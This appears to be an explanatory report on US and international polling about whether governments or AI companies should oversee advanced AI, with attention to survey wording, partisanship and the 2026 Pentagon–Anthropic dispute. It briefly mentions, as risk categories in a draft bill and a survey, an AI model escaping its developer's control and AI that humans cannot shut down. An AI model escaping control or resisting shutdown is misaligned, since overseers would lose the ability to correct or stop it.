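# Public trust in governments and technology companies to oversee advanced AI, and whether politicians prioritise long-term risks

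## Who could oversee advanced AI, and what trust in them means

Advanced AI loosely refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and work on tasks for hours. A few frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. Overseeing such a company means having the power to set rules for it, check that it complies, and stop or change what it does. Governments have long had this power over the makers of medicines and aircraft. People still disagree about who should have it over AI companies, and in particular whether the state or the companies should decide when a new model is safe enough to release.

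Three questions bear on the choice of who should oversee advanced AI. The first is whom the public trusts with this power. The second is whether a state that held it would serve the public or use the companies to serve those in office (co-option). The third is whether elected politicians would use it to guard against disasters that may never happen, or whether they undervalue benefits that arrive after the next election (electoral short-termism). The answers depend on one another. A government needs some public confidence to impose costly rules on a powerful industry, but that confidence is misplaced if the government is bent on co-option. Honest aims are of little use if politicians keep postponing action, and whether they act depends partly on what voters ask of them.

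### The candidates and their powers

National governments are the obvious candidates, since only a government can make and enforce rules that bind companies. Yet at the end of 2026 the US federal government had few standing powers over AI models. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but it rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, count this among the quick fixes used in place of proper legislation. California and New York have passed laws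 requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

Bills in Congress would give federal agencies more power to check AI systems and stop them. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

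AI companies could also oversee advanced AI, and by default they already do much of it. Unless the law requires otherwise, a developer tests its own model and decides whether to release it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five developers and finds that they differ widely on how much of this control they would give up. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a release if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Google prefers an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models. OpenAI would strengthen the government's existing testing centre but does not address whether the centre could halt a release. Meta rejects the premise of review before release and offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.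 However, a company's public position is an imperfect guide to what it will accept. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, which set such strict conditions for blocking a model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

Independent auditors, or third-party evaluators, are outside organisations that test models or check whether a company followed its own procedures. They cannot compel companies to act, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, has argued that they cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An opinion piece in the Financial Express, *Question mark over AI giants' audits*,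 questions how independent auditors are if a company can hold up a finding because it dislikes the wording. Some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives much attention to catastrophic risks, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Even a trusted auditor may be unable to do the job, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

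An international body could apply one standard across several countries, which matters if each country fears that its own restraint will only help a rival. So far, such a body has only been proposed for frontier models. According to the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic favours global coordination around a standards body that could control pauses and delays in model releases.

These candidates could share oversight. Several technology executives have praised the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency supervises it, so Ramzanali and Lenhart treat it as evidence that self-regulation works only on top of public regulation. A survey that offers "government" and "companies" as alternatives therefore simplifies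 the choice, which in practice is often about how to divide powers between them.

### Four things that "trust" can mean

Institutional trust is the belief that an institution is able and willing to do a given task well. This definition draws on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. The paper traced that willingness to the other party's perceived ability, benevolence (whether it means well, apart from profit) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles), and argued that each can vary independently of the others. The model concerned individuals within organisations, so applying it to states and corporations extends it. A World Bank chapter on measuring trust in public institutions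 makes a similar distinction between competence, such as reliability and responsiveness, and values, such as openness, integrity and fairness.

Trust also depends on the task. A person may trust the army to help in a flood but not to run a school. In *Conditional Values*, a preprint on attitudes to AI in 24 countries, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) warn against treating trust in technology companies, regulators and scientific experts as interchangeable.

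Reports of public opinion on AI often confuse four things. The first is confidence that an institution is competent, for instance that a government agency could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The second is belief that the institution means well, since a capable agency may still serve the interests of a president or an industry. The third is preference for one institution over another, which can be strong even when a person thinks poorly of all of them. The fourth is demand for regulation, which someone may hold without much faith in whoever would write the rules. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and noted similar confusion among researchers, who often use the terms trust, attitude, opinion and acceptance interchangeably.

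Suppose a pollster calls a woman named Ruth. She has little confidence in the federal government to regulate AI, because she thinks officials barely understand it and listen too much to donors. She has even less confidence in technology companies, which she thinks understand AI very well but will release whatever makes money. Asked which of the two should decide whether a new model is safe, she picks the government, because she can vote against a politician but has no vote at OpenAI. She also says the government should do more to regulate AI. Her answers are consistent, but a headline writer could use the first to report that Americans do not trust the government with AI and the last to report that they want it to step in.

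Many Americans probably want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*). In a Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). If both surveys describe the same public, at least about three in ten adults must hold both views, because the two groups are too large not to overlap.

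It is less clear whether distrust causes the demand for rules. An essay in IPS Journal argues that it tends to, citing the example of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar claim with 14,239 adults in seven countries. They found no significant link between people's support for regulating AI and their trust in technology firms or in government. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were those who knew more about it. This does not settle what would happen after a crisis, when trust may fall and fear rise together, but it is evidence against treating support for regulation as a sign of trust in the regulator.

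### How to read the survey questions

A rating question asks people to rate their confidence in one institution at a time. In OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), a survey by an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, respondents rated their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. Across 33 countries, 43% gave it 4 or less and 40% gave it 6 or more. Such a question lets people say they distrust every institution, which is often how they feel, but it doesn't show which one they would choose if they had to. The question also has to name a specific institution, because the same respondents trusted the police and courts more than the national government, and an order to shut down an AI model might come from any of several agencies or need a judge's approval. Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* put trust in the US federal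 government at 27%, but that figure covers everything from pensions to war, so it is only a limited guide to trust in the government's oversight of AI.

In a choice question, respondents say which of two or more institutions should decide, or which one they trust more. Their answers rank the institutions but do not show how much they trust each one. Someone who rates the government at 3 out of 10 and the companies at 2 gives the same answer as someone who rates them at 9 and 1. Respondents who would prefer an independent auditor also cannot say so unless the pollster offers that option. Lundgren and Tallberg dealt with part of this problem by asking people both to choose between two proposals and to rate each one. On average, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, but still rated the proposals with self-regulation above the midpoint of the scale.

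In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different wordings or options, so any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the wording or the options. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals that varied in their aim (innovation or safety), who would govern (the state or the firms) and the level of authority (national or international). By averaging over all the combinations, the researchers could estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal. Survey experiments are still uncommon in this field. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 12.4% used them and nearly 60% used ordinary surveys. The weakness of these experiments is that respondents judge short descriptions of hypothetical rules, without being exposed to lobbying for or against the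 rules or having to pay for them.

The margin of error measures how far a random sample's result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. For a share *p* among *n* people it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true figure lies within that distance of the result in roughly 95 samples out of 100. For a share near one half, the margin is 1.4 percentage points with 5,119 respondents, the size of Pew's February 2026 survey, and 3.1 points with 1,000. Weighting a sample to resemble the population usually widens the margin, and so does looking at a subgroup, such as the supporters of one party. A change between two surveys must be larger than the margin for a single survey to be credible, because both figures have sampling error. The formula does not strictly apply to samples that pollsters fill by quota from online panels, as the OECD did in most countries, and it does not cover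 errors caused by the question itself.

Question wording can change survey answers by more than the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI "effectively", and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it "responsibly". The first question is mainly about competence, while the second leans towards good intentions, so the gap between the results is weak evidence about which institution people would rather have in charge. Differences in wording also affect comparisons over time. Pew reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but notes that the 2024 question was worded differently and was asked only of people who had heard of chatbots.

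### Catastrophic risk, and whether it is "long-term"

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Lawmakers have to set a threshold somewhere in that range. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government seek to block a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has come near that scale. Fifty casualties is closer to a bad industrial accident than to extinction, so two people who both say they worry about catastrophic AI risk may have very different events in mind.

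Writers on politics often call such risks "long-term". The label suits an asteroid strike, which may be many centuries away, but it is disputed for AI. Some researchers expect systems capable of catastrophic harm within years, while others think they are decades off or doubt that they will come at all. To the first group, the label seems to justify waiting. The draft bill, like this group, treats the danger as potentially near, and would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

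Separating when a harm would occur from when politicians would be rewarded for preventing it resolves part of the dispute. Short timelines make action more urgent, but not much easier to win votes with. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, so a danger three years away is already beyond the next vote. Even when a danger is only a month away, politicians struggle to get credit for preventing it, because voters never see the disaster and have to take the benefit on trust. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) describes uncertainty and long time horizons as conditions that leave government decisions especially open to scepticism.

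An issue's salience is the weight voters give it when deciding how to vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. Nearly everyone may favour safety tests for AI and still vote based on the price of food. The OECD measures something close to salience by asking people to name the three most important issues facing their country, and inflation came first, at 52%. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centers, so the 56% could include voters angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills as well as voters who fear a catastrophe from AI.

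## Surveys that rate governments and companies separately

Most polls about trust in AI oversight use rating questions. The non-partisan Pew Research Center asked Americans the same two rating questions in August 2024 and February 2026. The presidency changed hands between the surveys, which helps to separate doubts about government in general from doubts about whoever is running it.

### Pew's surveys of Americans

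Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, most online and some by telephone. In separate questions, it asked how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew randomised the order of the questions so that neither would consistently influence answers to the other.

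Sixty-seven percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the government (41% had not too much and 26% had none), while 20% had some and 5% had a great deal or quite a bit. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in companies (38% had not too much and 21% had none), while 25% had some and 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Most of the rest were unsure.

The share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. The share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%, which accounts for the whole increase. Pew puts the margin of error for the 2026 sample at 1.6 points. If the margin was similar in 2024, the margin on the change is about 2.3 points (the square root of 1.6² + 1.6²), so sampling error is unlikely to explain a five-point rise. The share who doubted companies was 59% in both years.

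Opinion within each party shifted much more than these totals show. The table gives Pew Research Center's figures for people with little or no confidence, and counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| Institution and task | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
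| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the 2024 survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, was president during the 2026 one. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that people trust a government more when their own party runs it. The Next Web (2026) cites a separate Pew survey from March 2025, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. The timing supports this explanation, because Republicans were already the more trusting party about two months after Trump's inauguration, when his administration had little record on AI beyond revoking Biden's executive order on the subject.

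Democrats may also have been reacting to policy. In the 2024 survey, 64% of Democrats worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). People with that worry had reason to lose confidence in an administration that favoured lighter regulation. But 55% of Republicans had the same worry, and Republican confidence in the government rose under that administration. Policy therefore can't be the main reason Republican confidence rose, though it may help explain why Democratic confidence changed by 20 points and Republican confidence by only nine.

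Most Democrats and Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI even when their own party held the White House (54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026). A change of president seems to affect which Americans distrust the government on AI much more than how many do. Distrust fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by 20 points among Democrats. Including those who lean towards each party, Republicans made up 46% of Pew's 2026 sample and Democrats 49%, so the two shifts add up to a net increase of between five and six points, which is roughly what Pew found.

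Opinions of companies also split along party lines, which is harder to explain. Republicans and Democrats doubted companies almost equally in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026. Respondents may have come to see the large technology companies as allies of the administration, but Pew did not ask for their reasons.

People who know more about AI do not seem to have much more confidence in either institution. Pew also surveyed 1,013 US-based experts in the second half of 2024, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. McClain and colleagues report that 53% of them had little or no confidence in the government and 55% had little or none in companies. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups had similar views of the government. Experts in business may know more about how carefully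 companies behave, or they may just think well of their employers.

### Whether Americans trust companies more

In Pew's 2026 figures, the share of Americans who doubt companies on developing AI is eight points lower than the share who doubt the government on regulating it. The gap is too large to put down to sampling error, but it doesn't show that Americans trust companies with AI more than they trust the government, because developing AI and regulating it are different tasks. Similarly, a diner may be fairly confident that restaurants cook their food safely, and much less confident that the city's inspectors catch the ones that don't, without wanting restaurants to inspect themselves.

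To rank governments and companies as overseers, a pollster would have to ask about the same task in the same words. Pew's pair of questions does not include, for example, one about how much confidence people have in companies to regulate themselves effectively. Verasight, another polling company, has asked respondents to compare the two directly.

The party figures are another reason for caution about treating these ratings as a settled view on whether states or companies are better suited to control AI. In 2024, more Democrats doubted companies (59%) than doubted the government (54%). By 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the order had reversed, with 74% doubting the government and 65% doubting companies.

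For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked Americans how far they trusted various people and organisations to use AI responsibly, using the same wording for each. AI companies had a net score of −14, meaning that distrust outweighed trust by 14 points. Large technology companies scored −18 and news organisations −22, and the federal government also scored below the AI companies. Only the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores.

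This is better evidence than Pew's that Americans think more highly of AI companies than of the government, because differences in the task cannot explain it. However, the task was using AI, not regulating it. Someone who dislikes an agency using AI to decide benefit claims or watch protesters might still want an agency to test new models. Suspicion of governments using AI is common outside the US too. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, which draws on its 2025 trust survey, concludes that most people remain sceptical of AI in government services.

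CBS News (2026) instead asked people to predict what the government would do and to judge the companies' motives. YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults for the poll on 13–15 May 2026, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Two-thirds thought that government policy would certainly or probably not make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. Majorities of every age group and education level agreed, as did most Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided. The result is close to Pew's 67% despite the different wording and sample, so it is fairly safe to say that about two in three Americans doubt the federal government on AI. It is less clear whether they doubt its competence or its intentions.

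The CBS poll listed possible reasons why AI developers encourage people to use the technology. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, and smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks simpler. Since each reason had majority support, many respondents must believe that companies have both selfish and public-spirited motives. The poll had no matching question about the government's motives, so it cannot show which institution people think has better intentions.

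These results are also hard to apply to advanced AI because most respondents are probably thinking about something more ordinary. When Pew asked its 2026 sample what type of AI first came to mind, the most common answers were chatbots (29%), robots and science fiction (8%), and images and videos (7%). In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A respondent who has no confidence in the government to regulate AI could be thinking of data leaks or fake videos, and might answer differently about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The phrase "U.S. companies" in the questions also covers every bank or hospital that uses AI, as well as the few firms that build frontier models.

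### Trust in governments across countries

The most widely quoted international figures come from an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, reports that an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest figure (31%), followed by Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). Britain was at 39%, Germany at 49% and India at 65%. The four highest figures were all in Southeast Asia: Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%).

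The same survey's question about companies is about privacy. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 48% trusted companies that use AI to keep their data safe, and compares this with the 54% for governments under the heading that people are "more likely to trust governments than business on AI". The two questions are not equivalent, because keeping customers' data safe is a narrower task than regulating a technology, and the companies in question are any that use AI. The comparison people draw from Pew's American figures has the same flaw, though it favours companies. Neither survey included a question asking respondents to choose between the two, so these figures don't show that Americans prefer companies or that the world prefers governments.

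In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country, with the highest trust in India and the lowest in Greece. (The median is the middle country's figure, so a small country counts as much as a large one.) According to Stanford HAI, the medians were 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. A median of 60% actively distrusted China to regulate AI, according to Combs's *AI anxiety* in The National.

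Trust varied widely around these medians. People in Germany and the Netherlands were among the most trusting of the EU, while those in Greece and Italy, also member states, were among the least. In Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, people were more likely to trust China than the US. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not, while 43% trusted the EU.

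That 44% is hard to reconcile with the 31% that Ipsos found at about the same time. Ipsos asked about trust in the government to regulate "responsibly", while Pew named the country and asked about regulating "effectively", and people may think better of "the US" than of "the US government". Differences in samples and answer scales may also have contributed. The order of countries differs too, with India above Indonesia in Pew's survey but 11 points below it in Ipsos's. Small differences between countries in either survey are therefore weak evidence, but a gap of 50 points, like the one between Singapore and the US, is far too large for wording to explain.

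*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of public attitudes, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Its results often appear alongside those of Ipsos and Pew, but the figures Stanford HAI reports from it measure trust in the technology. The researchers asked employees whether they relied on what AI systems told them and were willing to share information with them. On that measure, 53% trusted AI at work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

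A person can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company behind it or the state that regulates it, so the Melbourne figures do not establish who should oversee AI. They do show that many of the countries where people trust AI most are middle-income countries in Asia and Africa or wealthy Gulf states, which partly matches the pattern for trust in governments. Some of this may be due to who answered the survey, which was online. In Nigeria, for example, respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. However, the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

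### Why the answers differ between countries

General trust in government probably explains much of the variation. Few people know how their country regulates AI, so when asked about it they are likely to fall back on what they think of the government overall. In the US, 31% of people trusted the government on AI in the Ipsos survey, close to the 27% who, according to the Partnership for Public Service, trust the federal government in general. Pew Research Center reports in *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* that Americans' general trust in their government is close to its lowest level in nearly seven decades of polling. Pew also found that people who saw China, the US or the EU more favourably overall were more likely to trust it to regulate AI.

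Differences in awareness of AI support the same conclusion. Pew Research Center found that around half of adults in the US, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 14% in India. Yet Indian respondents had the most trust in their own country to regulate AI, and most of them can't have based that trust on detailed knowledge of their government's AI policy.

The published comparisons by Ipsos and Pew give national percentages for AI alone, which leaves open how much of the difference between countries comes from general trust in government rather than from their records on AI. Researchers could test this by asking the same people whether they trust their government in general and whether they trust it on AI, then measuring how much of the difference between countries remains after adjusting for general trust. If none remained, the AI question would add nothing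 to an ordinary question about trust in government.

Which party holds power also affects the answers, as the American reversal shows, and Ipsos and Pew both ran their international surveys within a few months of Trump's return to office. But American confidence was also low under Biden. In Pew's domestic survey, the share with at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI was 29% under Biden in August 2024 and 25% under Trump in February 2026. In an evenly divided country, one party's gain in confidence roughly offsets the other's loss. A change of government could move the national figure much further in a country where a large majority supports one party.

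Ipsos (2025) suggests that low trust in the government could account for some of the nervousness about AI in the US, and notes that many of the countries most excited about AI also have high trust in government regulation. But excitement about AI could just as well raise trust in regulation, since people who are excited may see little for the government to get wrong. Japan also fits Ipsos's explanation poorly, since only 32% of people there trusted the government on AI in Ipsos's survey, yet Japan was among the least worried countries in Pew's, according to Combs.

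Respondents in some countries are more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, which raises every figure based on agreement. In the Ipsos survey, over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore agreed that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. These four countries also had the highest trust in their governments. This could reflect real optimism about both technology and government, or partly a habit of agreeing.

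People living under authoritarian rule have a stronger reason to give a positive answer, because they may fear the authorities will learn their answers. Singapore has had the same ruling party since 1959 and restricts political speech, so some of its 81% might have answered out of caution. But its government also has a reputation for competence, so the trust may be sincere, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by asking directly.

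Researchers sometimes address this problem with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed an opinion. If a direct question had produced 80%, the 20-point gap would suggest that people were hiding their distrust. The Ipsos and Pew figures come from direct questions.

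Fear can't explain the overall pattern, however. India, Indonesia, Chile and Mexico all hold competitive elections and had high trust, with Chile and Mexico both at 67% in the Ipsos survey. Only 33% of Hungarians and 48% of Turks trusted their governments on AI, although both governments had faced years of criticism for weakening the courts and the press. Many people there were evidently willing to tell a pollster that they did not trust the state.

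The problem would be greatest in China, but Ipsos's comparison of trust in governments leaves China out, even though the company supplied Stanford with Chinese data on other questions. The international figures therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people in China, the main rival of the US in building AI, trust the state to oversee it.

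## Surveys and experiments that ask people to choose an overseer

Rating questions show that many Americans distrust both the government and AI companies, but not which of the two they would put in charge. When pollsters ask people to choose, more usually pick the government than the companies on questions of safety, though large shares decline to pick either. But earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military uses of AI, more Americans sided with Anthropic. Both results make sense if people care more about caution than about which institution insists on it.

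### Who should have the final say on safety

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026, while Anthropic and the US government were arguing over the safety of a new model. The margin of error is 2.8 points. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the dates as 18–29 June, but the questionnaire in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives 18–19 June.

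Verasight reports that 49% of respondents thought the government should have the final say in AI safety disputes in general, 15% thought AI companies should, and 35% answered "I'm not sure" (the figures are rounded). On the dispute then in the news, 30% trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

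Undecided respondents could overturn the result on trust much more easily than the result on who should have the final say. Anthropic would draw level on trust if about 64% of them sided with it, while companies would draw level on the final say only if practically all of them sided with companies.

Many of the 56% were probably answering honestly, since only about half of the sample had heard of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and fewer than one in ten had used it in the previous 30 days. But neither question let people say they trusted neither side, so some who distrusted both may have chosen "not sure" or "not familiar enough".

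The wording of the final-say question, if anything, favoured the companies. The option for them came with a reason ("since they understand the technology better than regulators"), while the option for the government had none. The order of the questions may have worked against the companies. Just before these two questions, respondents had answered others about biological weapons, cyberattacks on hospitals and AI that humans can no longer shut down. They had also been asked about the regulations that AI companies propose for their own industry, which 43% thought were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9% to protect the public. People who had just said the proposals were designed to benefit the companies were probably less inclined to give them the final say. Verasight could have measured this effect by asking half the sample the final-say question first.

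Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to give the government the final say (53% and 52%). This is surprising because the parties split sharply over whether they trust the government to regulate AI. Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. According to Verasight, Democrats also leaned towards the government, even though the president was a Republican.

Support was much higher for specific safeguards. In the same survey, 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before deployment, 89% supported making them publish safety-test results, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk".

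At least 32% of respondents must therefore have supported the power to block a release without choosing the government for the final say. One reason is that the questions about safeguards had no "not sure" option, so everyone had to support or oppose. The condition at the end of the question also makes it easier to say yes, since it assumes that someone has already established the risk. And a person can want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release without wanting it to have the final say in every dispute with a company.

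### What happens when the list is longer

Surveys that offer only two possible overseers can hide a preference for another, but a long list can mislead too. In December 2025, pollsters working for Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten wanted no regulation. The differences between the top three are within the margin of error, so the poll doesn't establish that more voters prefer the industry than state governments or Congress.

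The list also split government into state governments, Congress and the president, which together had 61%, more than double the industry's share. Excluding those who wanted no regulation, about 69% chose some part of government and 31% the industry. On Verasight's final-say question, the corresponding figures were 77% and 23%, excluding the undecided. The two polls therefore agree fairly well, although they look very different at first.

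The surveys agree less on which part of government should take charge. In the Fox News poll, slightly more people chose the states than Congress. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. "Congress" probably appeals to fewer people than "the federal government", which can also mean a specialist agency.

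Scientific bodies rank near the top when surveys include them as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. The polling company Morning Consult ran a survey in February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted body on AI decisions, though at only 22%. The military and AI companies had 14% each, and 25% didn't know whom to trust.

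An independent body is often the most popular choice, but no candidate comes close to a majority. This suggests that some of the 49% who would give the government the final say may have wanted an outsider to check the companies, and the government was the only outsider they could choose.

When pollsters let people give responsibility to more than one institution, many do. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI, 51% thought the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026 (margin of error 2.5 points), Americans thought companies and the government should manage AI together (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to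 restrict AI development than to promote it.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found support for a similar division of labour. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that many respondents lacked confidence in AI companies' ability to regulate themselves, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. A major role for officials still leaves plenty for companies to do. "Both" is also an easy answer, because respondents don't have to say what should happen when officials and companies disagree. Verasight's final-say question is useful, despite its faults, because it covers that case.

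### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Several pollsters asked the public which side should prevail. YouGov (2026) ran a poll for *The Economist*, and Change Research surveyed registered voters in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Data for Progress (2026) surveyed likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes government surveillance.

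| Poll (2026) | Question | For the company | For the government or military | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF, 25 February | May companies restrict how their technology is used, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Data for Progress, 6–8 March | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% | 39% | 9% |
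| YouGov, 6–9 March | May companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI tools any way it wants? | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | What should happen if a company objects to certain military uses? | 42% | 17% | 41%, including 23% for a compromise |

The company's side led by 14 to 25 points in all four polls, despite their different sponsors and wordings. Support for the government ranged from 17% to 39% and was lowest when respondents could choose a compromise. Morning Consult found much the same in a 6–8 March poll of 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 41% thought the government should negotiate limits or safeguards with a company that refuses such uses, 12% thought it should require the company to allow them, and 16% would ban the company from doing business in the US.

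Few people had followed this dispute. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about it and 12% had heard a lot. Those who knew little may have responded mainly to the description in the question, and any mention of autonomous weapons or mass surveillance favours the company's side.

Democrats and Republicans were further apart when the question more closely resembled a party contest. ITIF asked about "private AI companies" and found that 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favoured letting them set limits. In YouGov's poll, which asked about the military, the figures were 64% and 24%. When Change Research described the dispute as one between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 78% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic. The gaps were 15, 40 and 64 points respectively, though the polls had different samples and dates.

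Americans preferred Anthropic's judgement to the government's in March, but the reverse was true in June. The simpler explanation is that the two sides had swapped roles, though Americans may instead have changed their minds about the company. In March, the company wanted to restrict AI and the government wanted fewer restrictions. By June, the government had stepped in over the safety of a new model and the company was defending the model. Both times, more people supported the side that wanted restrictions.

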